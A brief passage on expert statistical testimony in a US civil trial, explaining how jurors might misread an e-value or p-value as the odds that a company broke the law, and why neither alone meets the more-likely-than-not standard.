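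The witness's harder task is to keep jurors from misreading an e-value as the odds that the company broke the law. Jurors could take "20 to 1" that way if the witness explains the e-value as a bet, and they could misread a p-value similarly. A US civil court usually has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, and neither an e-value nor a p-value is enough to determine that alone.
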